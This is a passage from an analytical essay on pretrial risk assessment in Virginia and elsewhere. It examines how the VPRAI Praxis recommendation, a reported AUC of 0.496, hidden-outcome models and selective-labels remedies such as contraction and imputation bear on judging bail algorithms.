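| 3 (5–6) | Release, monitoring | Release, monitoring | Release, I | Release, I | Detain |
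| 4 (7–8) | Release, I | Release, I | Release, II | Release, II | Detain |
| 5 (9–10) | Release, II | Release, II | Release, III | Detain | Detain |
| 6 (11–14) | Detain | Detain | Detain | Detain | Detain |

"Monitoring" is the lightest supervision, with no meetings. Level I adds a face-to-face meeting every month, Level II every other week, and Level III every week.

The Praxis recommends detention for everyone at level 6, for people charged with violent misdemeanors at level 5 and above, and for people charged with violent felonies or firearm offenses at level 3 and above. The defendant in the earlier example has 5 points, which puts him at level 3. If he is charged with illegally carrying a concealed weapon, the Praxis recommends detention. Another man, charged with felony theft, has a pending charge and a criminal record and is already under supervision for an earlier case. His 9 points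 put him at level 5, but the Praxis recommends release with weekly meetings.

In the 2016 data, 14.9% of people at level 3 had a failure of some kind, compared with 29.3% at level 5. Any cutoff on the score that flagged the man at level 3 would also flag the man at level 5. The Praxis flags only the man at level 3, so its recommendation is not a cutoff on the score, and its operating point doesn't have to lie on the score's curve.

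### Above or below the score's curve

An example shows where the point might land. Rose gives the share of defendants at each of the revised tool's six levels, along with the failure rates. Suppose that at every level 20% of defendants have a violent felony or firearm charge and 10% have a violent misdemeanor. (In the sample used to revise the tool, 27% had a violent or firearm charge of some kind.) Suppose also that people at the same level fail at the same rate whatever their charge. Out of 1,000 defendants, the Praxis would flag 144. The table compares them with the 144 whom the score alone would flag, starting from the top level:

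| Risk level | Defendants | Failure rate | Flagged by the Praxis | Flagged by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 37.1% | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 29.3% | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 190 | 21.4% | 38 | 14 |
| 3 | 230 | 14.9% | 46 | 0 |
| 2 | 230 | 9.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 220 | 6.1% | 0 | 0 |

About 151 of the 1,000 would fail. The Praxis would flag 35 of them, the score 43 and a random draw 22. The Praxis point is above the diagonal but below the score's curve because the table leaves 70 people at level 5 unflagged and flags 84 at levels 3 and 4 instead.

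This result depends on the assumption that the charge adds no information about failure. If people with violent or firearm charges failed more often than others at their level, the Praxis would do better. In this example, it would outperform the score if the people it flags at levels 3 to 5 failed at rates about 36% above the average for their levels.

The Virginia evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Danner and colleagues estimated how the charge affected failure in the same 14,382 cases, after accounting for demographics, time on supervision and the original tool's risk level. Compared with people charged with driving under the influence, people with violent charges had 0.8 times the odds of failing, those with firearm charges 1.5 times and those with drug charges 2.0 times. For new arrests alone, violent charges made almost no difference, while drug charges raised the odds by about 60%.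 A table designed only to predict failure would have been stricter with drug charges than with violent ones.

This evidence has limits. The sample includes only defendants whom judges released, and judges may have kept the most worrying violent defendants in jail. Officers may also have watched the released violent defendants more closely. The revised score also counts felony drug, theft and fraud charges, so it already includes some of the difference. And the Praxis may be stricter about violent charges because a new violent crime would do more harm than a missed hearing, which a test that counts every failure equally cannot take into account.

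### Reducing the Praxis to two values

The Praxis's cells contain six grades, from release without supervision, through monitoring and three levels of supervision, to detention. An analyst could treat these grades as an ordered scale and draw a curve with five operating points instead of the single one for "detain". The curve would show, for instance, whether people whom the Praxis assigned to weekly meetings failed more often than people it would release without supervision. Coding every kind of release as 0 discards that information.

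A curve of this kind would have its own problem, because supervision can change the outcome. Virginia randomly assigned its 29 pretrial agencies to groups that did or did not train their staff in the Praxis. Danner and colleagues found that supervised defendants in the agencies that trained their staff had about 20% lower odds of missing court and of being arrested again. The analysis overstates how certain the effect is, because it treated thousands of defendants as independent even though only 29 agencies were randomized. But if closer supervision prevents failures, people graded as riskier under the Praxis will look safer than they would have without that supervision.

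Testing the officer's advice instead of the Praxis entry creates another problem, because the advice can be "release", "detain" or "no recommendation", and "no recommendation" fits neither 0 nor 1. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services requires each agency's officers to agree with the Praxis at least 85% of the time and to give a reason when they don't.

Hochstedler Webb and Wells analyzed cases from January 2016 to December 2019. A timeline from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services dates the introduction of the revised VPRAI and Praxis to 2017, so the 2016 cases predate the version described above. The later cases probably fall under that version, because the release-or-detain advice in the table Rose presented in June 2018 matches the 2021 manual in all 30 cells.

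The earlier Praxis, last revised in February 2013, had five risk levels and eight charge categories. Its entries were "yes" or "no" to recommending release on recognizance or an unsecured bond, rather than "release" or "detain". A "no" did not necessarily mean detention, because a secured bond was still possible. The older table had "no" for all violent charges from the middle level up, including misdemeanors for which the newer table recommends release at levels 3 and 4. It had "yes" for theft and fraud even at the highest level, where the newer table recommends detention for everyone.

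Data that cover both versions of the table mix two rules with different operating points. The combined TPR is an average of the two TPRs, weighted by the number of people who failed under each version, and the combined FPR is an average of the two FPRs, weighted by the number who did not fail. The resulting point may not describe either version. An analyst can avoid this by splitting the cases at the date the local agency switched and reporting a TPR and FPR for each version.

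## A Virginia test in which the recommendation scored 0.496

The 0.496 for Virginia's recommendation comes from a worked example in a paper by Hochstedler Webb and Wells, which introduces two packages for the program R that correct for errors in yes-or-no variables. Their examples use bar exam results, diagnoses of high blood pressure in pregnancy, and pretrial records from Prince William County. They were not trying to validate the tool, and they don't report the number of failures or a confidence interval for the 0.496. But they tested the recommendation itself, whereas the Virginia and Palm Beach studies tested the score.

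### The Prince William County records

The records come from an earlier paper by the same two statisticians and a communication researcher, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*. They cover 1,990 defendants from January 2016 to December 2019:

| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,003 | 987 | 1,990 |
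| Flagged by the tool | 70 | 189 | 259 |
| Detained by a judge | 451 | 587 | 1,038 |
| Released | 552 | 400 | 952 |

The tool flagged 13.0% of these defendants and judges detained 52.2%, four times as many.

The researchers had to reconstruct the recommendation, and they kept only the charge categories for which they could do so. They list non-violent misdemeanors, driving under the influence, violent misdemeanors and firearm charges, but not felony theft, fraud or drug charges, or violent felonies without a gun. The current Praxis recommends detention for non-violent misdemeanors and driving under the influence only at the highest risk level, so many of the 259 flags probably went to people with firearm charges. The reconstruction also uses the recommendation in the Praxis table, which differs from what the pretrial officer told the judge in perhaps one case in five. Virginia changed the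 table in 2017, partway through the period.

### Treating failure as a hidden outcome

Judges detained more than half of these defendants, so the outcomes of those detained are missing. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues therefore treated pretrial failure as a hidden fact about each defendant, and the recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect signs of it, like two unreliable tests for a disease. Earlier methods of this kind required known error rates, assumed that the test never missed a case, or could handle only one test. The new method estimates the error rates from the data. It also lets them differ by race, because the researchers suspected that both the tool and the judges made different errors for Black and white defendants.

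The model has three parts. The first gives each defendant a probability of failure, p, from four risk factors:

log-odds of failure = −3.51 + 1.22 × (earlier missed court dates) + 0.73 (if unemployed) + 1.97 (if there is a history of drug abuse) + 0.28 × (earlier violent arrests)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A defendant with none of these factors has a 3% probability of failure. For an unemployed defendant with a history of drug abuse and one earlier violent arrest, the probability is 37%.

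The second part gives the chance that the tool flags a defendant, which depends only on the hidden outcome and the defendant's race. The third gives the chance that a judge detains the defendant, which depends on the recommendation, the hidden outcome and race.

To fit the model, the software starts with rough weights and estimates how likely each defendant is to be a hidden failure, given the risk factors, the recommendation and the judge's decision. It then refits all three parts of the model as if those probabilities were the outcomes, and repeats the two steps until the weights settle. It never uses a record of anyone missing court or committing a new crime.

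Under the fitted model, the failure rate was 17.9%, and the tool had a TPR of 67.5% and an FPR of 0.4% (reported in the paper as a specificity of 99.6%). For a two-valued output, those rates imply an area of about 0.84, which would be far higher than that of any tool in the review of six. The TPR was 86.0% for Black defendants and 49.3% for white defendants. The researchers also estimated that judges wrongly detained 51.4% of the Black defendants and 39.7% of the white defendants who would not have failed.

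### Two tests with different outcomes

Hochstedler Webb and Wells took the same fitted model and used p as a risk score. They tested it in two ways.

The first test includes all 1,990 people. Since many have no observed outcome, the test replaces each person's outcome with a probability of failure, w, which combines p with the recommendation and the judge's decision:

w = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

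Here a is the chance of that recommendation and decision for someone who would fail, and b is the chance for someone who would not. A person with w = 0.3 counts as three tenths of a failure and seven tenths of a success. The TPR at each cutoff is the sum of w for people above the cutoff, divided by the sum of w for everyone. The FPR is the same calculation with 1 − w in place of w. The area for the model's score was 0.838.

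The authors prefer this method because it avoids the selective labels problem, which arises when outcomes exist only for people whom a judge chose to release. But they considered it unsuitable for testing the tool because w comes from their own model, so they ran a second test using observed failures among released defendants only. The area was 0.668 for the model's score and 0.4962 for the recommendation. The average p was 19.4% among those who failed and 13.4% among those who did not. The authors concluded that their model predicts better than both chance and the tool.

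The code for the second test counts "detain" as the higher value, so reversed coding does not explain why the recommendation scored below 0.5.

### Only 36 released people were flagged

Neither paper states how many of the released defendants the tool had flagged, but we can work it out from the earlier one. Besides the hidden-outcome model, Hochstedler Webb and colleagues report a "naive" regression of the judge's decision on race, with separate estimates for flagged and unflagged defendants.

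For flagged white defendants, the log-odds of detention are 1.576, a probability of 82.9%, so judges detained 58 of the 70 and released 12. For flagged Black defendants, the log-odds are 1.576 + 0.352 = 1.928, a probability of 87.3%, so judges detained 165 of the 189 and released 24. In all, judges released 36 flagged people.

The same regression provides a check. For unflagged defendants, the log-odds of detention are −0.318 if they are white and 0.115 if they are Black, which means that judges detained 393 of 933 unflagged white defendants and 422 of 798 unflagged Black defendants. Adding the flagged detainees gives 451 white and 587 Black detainees, exactly the published totals.

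The 0.496 therefore depends on what happened to 36 people out of 952. Suppose that 15% of the released group failed, or 143 people. With only 36 people flagged, the area had to fall between 0.478, if none of them failed, and 0.626, if all of them did. At that rate, a random draw of 36 people would include 5.4 failures on average. An area of 0.496 corresponds to about 4.5, roughly one fewer.

The true failure rate is unknown, but it makes little difference. These are some of the whole-number combinations that produce an area of 0.4962:

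| Released people who failed | Share of the 952 | Flagged people who failed | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 6.8% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 97 | 10.2% | 3 | 3.7 |
| 128 | 13.4% | 4 | 4.8 |
| 159 | 16.7% | 5 | 6.0 |
| 189 | 19.9% | 6 | 7.1 |
| 219 | 23.0% | 7 | 8.3 |

In every row, one more failure among the 36 would have raised the area to about 0.50. Chance could easily produce a shortfall this small. If 15% of the group failed, about a third of random draws of 36 would contain four or fewer failures.

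The result in the third row also rules out very little. The approximate 95% interval for the area, 0.48 to 0.51, is narrow because so few people were flagged that the area could hardly differ from 0.5. The failure rate among flagged people is more informative. It was 4 out of 36, or 11%, with an interval from 3% to 26%, compared with 13.5% for everyone else. The true rate for flagged people could be anywhere from about a quarter of the others' rate to nearly twice it.

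The test found no sign that the recommendation predicted failure among released people, but it was too small to show that the recommendation was useless, let alone worse than chance. It also included only 36 of the 259 people the tool flagged, because judges detained the other 223. Judges presumably had reasons for releasing those 36, such as a stable home or a weak case. If those reasons were good, the 36 were safer than flagged people in general.

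### The observed failures contradict the model

The 36 people also provide a test of the hidden-outcome model, and it does badly.

The model's estimate of a 0.4% FPR implies that nearly everyone the tool flagged would have failed. Under the model, the tool flagged about six of the roughly 1,630 hidden successes, so the other 253 or so flagged people must be hidden failures. If the model's estimates for each race also held in the released group, practically all of the 36 flagged people there should have failed, along with about 21 of the 916 unflagged people. The recommendation's area would then have been about 0.8.

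The observed area was 0.4962. An area below 0.5 means that flagged people failed less often than unflagged people, whatever the overall failure rate. So unless more than half of the 952 released people failed, most of the 36 flagged people did not. Gaps in the records could hide some failures, but they would have to hide most of the failures among flagged people for the model to have performed well.

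The likely cause is the second part of the model, in which the risk factors can affect the recommendation only through the hidden outcome. But the tool calculates its score directly from such factors. Stanford Law School lists charge type, failure to appear, violent convictions, employment and drug abuse among the subjects of the tool's risk factors. If two defendants of the same race would both miss court but only one has a history of drug abuse, they do not have the same chance of being flagged. The model does not allow for this difference, so it has to attribute the link between drug abuse and being flagged to "failure".

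The weights are consistent with this explanation. A plain regression that predicts the recommendation from the same four factors gives weights of 1.03, 0.68, 1.74 and 0.26. The weights for hidden failure are 1.22, 0.73, 1.97 and 0.28, which are in the same order and only 8% to 19% larger. The hidden outcome is nearly a copy of the recommendation, adjusted somewhat for what judges did.

This undermines the 67.5% and the 99.6%, because a rule will score well against an outcome that resembles it. It also undermines the estimates of wrongful detention, which depend on knowing who would have failed. It doesn't affect the raw differences between the races. The tool flagged 19.1% of Black defendants and 7.0% of white defendants, and judges detained 59.5% of Black defendants and 45.0% of white defendants. Those figures show unequal treatment, but we can't tell from them how much of it reflects differences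 in risk.

The model estimates that judges detained every Black defendant who would have failed and whom the tool had not flagged. This estimate is especially implausible because it implies that none of the 376 unflagged Black defendants whom judges released failed. The authors warn that its standard error is extremely high (183, for a coefficient of 15.6).

Fitting the same three-part model to the same data by another method also gives different answers. In an appendix, Hochstedler Webb and Wells report a Bayesian version, which combines the data with loose prior assumptions about the weights. Its average estimates imply a TPR of about 41% and an FPR of about 4% for the tool, which give an area of 0.68 instead of 0.84.

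The simulations in the earlier paper show only that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The researchers generated artificial data from the model, and the software mostly recovered the values they had put in. But they set the failure rate at about 65%, far above any plausible rate for these defendants, and the artificial recommendations depended on the risk factors only through the true outcome, as the model assumes.

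### Why 0.838 is not a measure of prediction

The 0.838 has the same problem more directly, because the test uses the model's own estimates as the outcome. The score being tested, p, is also used to calculate w, so people with a high p tend to have a high w even if neither is related to missing court.

The recommendation affects w even more strongly. Under the model, a white defendant who would not fail has about a 1 in 640 million chance of being flagged. Every flagged white defendant therefore has a w of practically 1 and counts as a certain failure, including the 12 whom judges released. A flagged Black defendant whom a judge detained and whose p is 20% has a w of 0.96.

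Against this outcome, the model's score does no better than the tool. The authors did not run the adjusted test on the recommendation, but its TPR and FPR from the earlier paper serve much the same purpose and give an area of about 0.84. Comparing 0.838 with 0.496 is meaningless because the two predictors were scored on different outcomes, one of which favors whatever resembles the recommendation.

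Using everyone's records avoids leaving out detained people. But it replaces their missing outcomes with the model's guesses, and the results for the released group show that those guesses were poor.

### What the 0.668 shows

The model's 0.668 is better evidence because it is based on observed failures. Some of the people used to test the score had also been used to fit it, which would normally inflate the result. The inflation should be small here because the weights were fitted without using the observed failures. If 15% of the released group failed, Hanley and McNeil's shortcut gives an interval of about 0.62 to 0.72, well above 0.5.

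The model's score is a weighted sum of facts much like the ones the VPRAI uses, with weights close to those that best predict the VPRAI's own recommendation. This score ranked released defendants about as well as pretrial tools usually do. The county's data therefore give no reason to think that the VPRAI's inputs are worthless, although the authors did not test the VPRAI score itself.

It is harder to say how much better the model is than the recommendation, because the 0.668 is the area under a full curve and the 0.496 comes from a single point. With a 15% failure rate, a recommendation that flagged 36 released people, all of whom failed, would score only 0.626. Even with no wrong flags, it would score below the model at any failure rate above about 11%.

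A fairer test would flag the 36 released people with the highest p and count how many failed. The paper does not report that count, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores of people who failed and people who did not follow two bell curves of equal width. With a 15% failure rate and an area of 0.668, about 14 of the 36 would fail, which gives a single-point area of about 0.53. The model's advantage in area would shrink from 0.17 to about 0.04. If the assumption about the curves is even roughly right, catching 14 failures instead of four or five would still be a real improvement.

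### Assuming that the tool beats chance

The model sorts defendants into two hidden groups, but the data it uses cannot show which group contains the failures. The model fits equally well if the group labels are swapped, but swapping them reverses the sign of every weight in the formula for p and turns each p into 1 − p. The researchers therefore needed a rule for choosing the labels.

In the first version of the earlier paper, Hochstedler Webb and colleagues required both the tool and the judges to be right more than half the time about each group. In a May 2024 revision, they required only that the sum of the tool's TPR and (1 − FPR) be at least 1. They call this requirement realistic because the tool only has to do better than chance on average.

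For a two-valued output, that sum is twice the area. Among released people it was 2 × 0.4962, or 0.9924, so the tool narrowly failed the condition in the only group where anyone could check it. This does not refute the assumption, since the condition applies to all defendants and the shortfall could easily be due to chance. But the earlier paper cannot be evidence that the tool beats chance, because its authors assumed that it does in order to interpret their results.

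The observed failures support the choice of names, because swapping the names would have given the model's score an area of 0.332 instead of 0.668.

### Where the outcomes came from

Both versions of the earlier paper state that the dataset contains no records of crimes or missed court dates after the initial arrest. The later paper has the same number of defendants, from the same county and years, and the same fitted weights, but it includes an observed outcome for released people. Hochstedler Webb and Wells do not explain the difference. They may have obtained the outcomes later, or the earlier statement may have been too broad.

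The 0.496 depends on a handful of failures. Counting two or three failures missing from the data among the 36 flagged people would be enough to move the recommendation from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Hochstedler Webb and Wells define failure as missing a trial date or reoffending before it, but they do not say whether reoffending means an arrest, a charge or a conviction, or whether the records include arrests in other counties. They submitted the paper on January 14, 2025, and its listing shows no later version that might clarify this.

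Outsiders cannot check the records, because the agreement with the state restricts access to them. The authors instead provide *VPRAI synthetic data*, an artificial dataset of the same size that they made by altering every variable in the original. It includes failure outcomes. On this dataset the recommendation has an area of 0.716 and the model's score has 0.790, so anyone who runs the published code on the public data will find that the tool comfortably beats chance. That result is not evidence about real defendants, so it cannot confirm or correct the 0.496.

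A proper retest would need more flagged people who were released. It would need about 115 of them, roughly three times as many as in Prince William County, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if flagged people failed 25% of the time and others 15%. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project* describes a statewide dataset of 22,986 adults charged in October 2017, which might be large enough if it holds the information needed to reconstruct the recommendation. More cases would reduce the role of luck, but they would not show what people like the 223 flagged defendants whom judges detained would have done if released.

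## Handling the people whose outcomes are never seen

A defendant in jail cannot skip a court date or be arrested on the street, so a test against real outcomes covers only people judges released. This is called the selective labels problem, after the machine-learning term "label" for a known outcome. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease, traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirm only in the patients they choose to examine further.

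### What judges' decisions do to the AUC

Imagine 1,000 defendants at three risk levels, and suppose we know what each would do if released. Two courts hear the same 1,000 people. The table shows how many fail, out of how many people:

| Risk level | If everyone were released | Released by court A | Released by court B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 of 500 | 48 of 480 | 25 of 470 |
| Medium | 60 of 300 | 48 of 240 | 60 of 300 |
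| High | 80 of 200 | 20 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| AUC of the score | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.731 |

Court A detains mostly high-risk defendants, but within each risk level it can't tell who will fail. So the failure rates among released defendants stay at 10%, 20% and 40%. The AUC still drops because most of the high-risk defendants, whom the score separates best from the rest, are in jail.

Court B detains half of the high-level defendants in the same way. It also detains 30 low-level defendants because of something the tool doesn't record, such as a one-way plane ticket, and 25 of them would have failed. Detaining them removes half of the low-level failures from the data. Those failures were the score's worst mistakes, so the AUC rises.

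The tool and the defendants are identical in both courts. Real judges probably do some of what each court does, so you can't tell from the released group alone whether the AUC measured on it is too low or too high.

### Why a recommendation loses more than a score

Suppose the tool recommends detaining everyone at the high level. The recommendation's single-point area would be 0.636 if everyone were released, but it is 0.563 among the people court A releases. Looking only at released people therefore removes more than half of the recommendation's excess over 0.5, compared with a quarter of the score's.

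The score still distinguishes low-level defendants from medium-level ones, and court A releases most people in both groups. The recommendation treats those two groups alike, so its area depends entirely on the flagged people, whose outcomes are missing when judges follow the advice and detain them. If court A released only five of the 200 flagged people, two of whom failed, the recommendation's area would be 0.508 and the score's would be 0.602. If it released none, the TPR and FPR would both be zero and the recommendation's area would be exactly 0.5.

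A good recommendation that judges always follow therefore gets the same area under the curve as a worthless one. Judges in Prince William County detained most of the flagged defendants, which would have pulled the county's figure toward 0.5 regardless of the tool's quality.

The failure rate among flagged people depends less on how many of them are released. In court A it is 40%, against 13% for unflagged people, and it would still be 40% if the court released only five flagged people. But five people are too few to estimate it with any precision.

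### When supervision prevents the failure

A second distortion would remain even if judges released everyone. Suppose the court releases all 1,000 defendants but gives the high-level group reminders and weekly meetings, which cut their failures from 80 to 40. They now fail at the same rate as the medium group, and the score's AUC falls from 0.685 to 0.598. The AUC falls even though no outcome is missing and the tool correctly identified who needed help, because each prevented failure is counted as a wrong prediction.

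In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues credit Bushway and Smith with a similar point. If judges send all young offenders to a program that greatly reduces their risk, the data may show little or no link between age and crime.

Supervision can also raise the AUC. Supervised defendants have more conditions to break and an officer watching for violations, so a study that counts technical violations as failures may find more failures among high-scoring people because their scores led to supervision.

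The remedies for selective labels do not fix this, because the outcomes they fill in or compare still depend on the supervision people received. An analyst would need to compare similar defendants under different levels of supervision, ideally assigned at random. The two problems can make each other worse when an agency keeps updating its tool. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every accepted person has the same outcome, so a model refitted only to accepted people moves to the most extreme setting allowed.

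### Testing released people only, or assuming the worst

The simplest approach is to test the tool only on people who were released, as the Virginia, Palm Beach and California studies did. This is fine for measuring how well the tool ranks the people whom judges already release. The result applies to everyone who gets a score only if the released group resembles the detained group, which is unlikely when judges are trying to detain the riskier people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that researchers running validation studies often give too little thought to how their outcomes came to be observed.

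At the other extreme, an analyst can assume nothing about the detained and calculate the best and worst cases. Court A detained 150 flagged people and 80 unflagged ones. In the best case for the recommendation, all 150 would have failed and none of the 80 would have, which gives an area of 0.80. In the opposite case, the area is 0.44. The tool could therefore be better than any in the review of six or worse than a coin toss. In Prince William County, if about 13% of the released group failed, the range is roughly 0.38 to 0.81.

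Such bounds hold whatever the detained people would have done if released, but with this many people in jail they are usually too wide to support a conclusion. Narrowing them requires an assumption, such as that detained people would fail at least as often as released people at the same risk level. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how stronger assumptions yield narrower estimates in studies of how accurate and how fair any algorithm could be. If judges may have used information missing from the data, the method gives ranges for certain measures of error. It gives single estimates only if, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to the outcome and everyone had some chance of either decision.

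A worst-case calculation can still help in choosing a rule. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, using 1,891 cases. Outcomes were missing for a different reason in this study. The PSA is a fixed formula, so two people with the same risk factors always get the same flag, and the data contain no outcomes for such people under a different flag. Many models fit the data equally well but give different predictions for those unseen outcomes. The researchers therefore looked for a new rule that would compare well with the existing one even under the least favorable of those models. When they gave a new violent crime a low enough weight, they could safely flag fewer people for violence. When they gave it a high weight, the safest choice was the existing rule. For the PSA's recommendation on cash bail,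 the data were too noisy to justify any change.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Imputation means giving each detained person the failure rate of released people with the same recorded facts. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, those the judge detained would have failed at the same rate as those the judge released.

That is true in court A but not in court B. In court A, filling in failure rates of 10%, 20% and 40% for the detained defendants recovers the correct AUC of 0.685. In court B, the 30 low-level detainees would get the 5.3% failure rate of the low-level people the court released, or about 1.6 failures instead of 25. The resulting AUC is 0.747, further from the truth than the 0.731 from ignoring the detainees.

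Imputation also fails if judges release nobody with a given set of facts, because there are then no observed outcomes for people with those facts to impute from. A model will still produce an estimate for them, but it comes from the model's assumptions.

Some methods try to use what the decision-makers knew. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, assuming their agreement reflects expertise. In bail, that would mean counting a defendant as a likely failure if nearly every judge would detain them. But judges may also agree because they share a prejudice, and a tool that copied it would then score better against the filled-in outcomes. The hidden-outcome model for Prince William County had a similar risk.

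*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) handles patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of how doctors treated them. It tests the model in the usual way on patients with known outcomes, and separately against experts' guesses for the others. Separating the results at least shows how much depends on guesswork. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a model's predictions for unseen outcomes to compare groups, so any error in those predictions carries over to the comparison.

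### Contraction: letting a lenient judge supply the outcomes

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. A lenient judge's caseload therefore contains outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this in a method called contraction, which they introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It works as follows:

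1. Find the judge with the highest release rate, and take that judge's whole caseload of N people.
2. Keep the people whom the judge released, and rank them from highest to lowest predicted risk.
3. Choose a lower release rate, r, that matches a stricter judge.
4. Remove people from the top of the list until only r × N remain.
5. Count the failures among those who remain and divide by N.
6. Compare the result with the stricter judge's failures divided by that judge's caseload.

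Say the lenient judge heard 1,000 cases and released 900 people, 135 of whom failed. Jailing the 100 of those 900 with the highest algorithm scores would match the release rate of a judge who releases 80%. If 40 of those 100 had failed, 95 failures remain, or 9.5% of the caseload. If the stricter judge also heard 1,000 cases and had 110 failures, or 11%, the algorithm's choices led to fewer failures with the same number of people in jail.

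This calculation uses only observed outcomes, because the algorithm chooses whom to jail from among people who were in fact released. However, contraction cannot test a release rate above the most lenient judge's, and it uses only a fraction of the data. It also gives a failure rate at a chosen release rate, not an AUC.

The method fails if the two judges received different kinds of cases. It can also credit the algorithm for the lenient judge's skill, because that judge's 100 detentions are part of the result. If that judge was unusually good at spotting people who would flee, the combination would beat the stricter judge even if the algorithm added little.

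### The New York City study

Kleinberg and colleagues used both judge comparisons and imputation on a far larger scale. They started with 1,460,462 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013, of which 758,027 involved a decision about pretrial release. They set aside about 203,000 of those for a final test, trained their algorithm on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938.

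Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the algorithm predicted only missed court dates. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, which makes its headline results easy to misread.

The algorithm combined many small decision trees, using the current charge, the criminal record and age. Its AUC among released defendants was 0.707. The researchers put little weight on that figure because it doesn't show whether the algorithm could improve on judges. Even a weak algorithm could help if judges released people at random, but one with a high AUC could add nothing if they already ranked defendants perfectly.

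Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whose predicted risk was in the top 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and been reluctant to jail anyone.

To tell these apart, the researchers grouped judges into fifths by leniency, comparing only judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If those judges had jailed the riskiest people first, all of the extra detainees could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. The algorithm could have started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges and jailed them in order of predicted risk. This could have prevented 20.1% of missed court dates with the same extra detention, or matched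 the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing an extra 2.8% of defendants.

This comparison could overstate the algorithm's performance if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risk. The researchers therefore trained a second model only on people whom those judges had released, and used it to predict failures among people whom stricter judges had released. The predictions would have been too low if the lenient judges had screened out hidden risks better than the others, but they closely matched the actual failure rates.

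The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. It releases some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to impute their outcomes from those of similar released defendants. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. With the same number of missed court dates, the jailed share fell from 26.4% to 15.4%, a drop of 42.0%. The published version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) gives the drop as 41.9%.

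Most of the gain at a constant release rate doesn't depend on the imputation, because it came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes are known. The researchers also tried a harsh assumption: everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have detained was certain to miss court if released. Under that assumption, the algorithm could still reduce missed court dates by about 14% (58.3% of the original gain) or the number of people in jail by about 19% (44.2% of the original gain). This bound is much more persuasive than the headline figures, though it still assumes that judges would follow the algorithm every time.

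A replication on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties counted both missed court dates and new arrests as failures. It found 18.8% fewer failures at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail with the same number of failures. The data did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison by judge leniency.

### Were the judges aiming at something else?

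When an algorithm predicts missed court dates better than judges do, the judges may have been trying to prevent something else. A judge worried about violence, for example, might release a forgetful shoplifter and jail a dangerous man who always comes to court. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias and tested several versions of it.

They also measured other crimes under the rule that predicted only missed court dates. With the same number of people in jail, new arrests fell by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape or robbery fell by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes cut arrests for them by 57.3% and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did. So a judge who cared about any mixture of these outcomes could have done better on all of them.

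Under the judges, 88.9% of jailed defendants were Black or Hispanic, compared with 90.1% under the algorithm. When the researchers required the algorithm to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage.

Judges might also want to avoid detaining people who would lose a job or leave children without care. The New York data did not record employment or family status, so the researchers pointed to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, where judges changed their decisions after receiving guidelines based on predicted risk. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. This argument is the weakest part of their reply, because a judge may follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid criticism. The objection about jobs and families therefore remains open, although the researchers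 have a good answer to the one about crime.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction uses lenient judges' cases to simulate stricter release decisions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull instead estimate what would happen if every defendant were released. If a "supremely lenient" judge received cases at random and released nearly everyone, that judge's failure rate would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they plot each real judge's failure rate among released people against the judge's release rate, fit a line, and extend it to 100% release.

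They applied this to 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as failure. They estimated that 34.6% of all white defendants and 43.6% of all Black defendants would fail if released.

A second set of lines estimates that 22.6% of all white defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants would both fail and be recommended for release by an algorithm the researchers had built. Dividing these figures by the failure rates shows that the algorithm would recommend releasing 65% of the white defendants who would fail and 49% of the Black defendants who would. Its TPR is therefore about 35% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants.

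The researchers define algorithmic discrimination as a difference in recommendations between people of different races who would behave the same way if released. On average, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same outcome, although race was not one of its inputs. The figure was 1.2 points lower when calculated from released people alone, so selective labels hid only a small part of the disparity.

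The estimates also provide a TPR and an FPR for a release-or-detain recommendation across all defendants, which the Virginia test lacked. If the sample was split about evenly between the two races, the overall TPR was about 44% and the FPR about 16%, which gives a single-point area of about 0.64.

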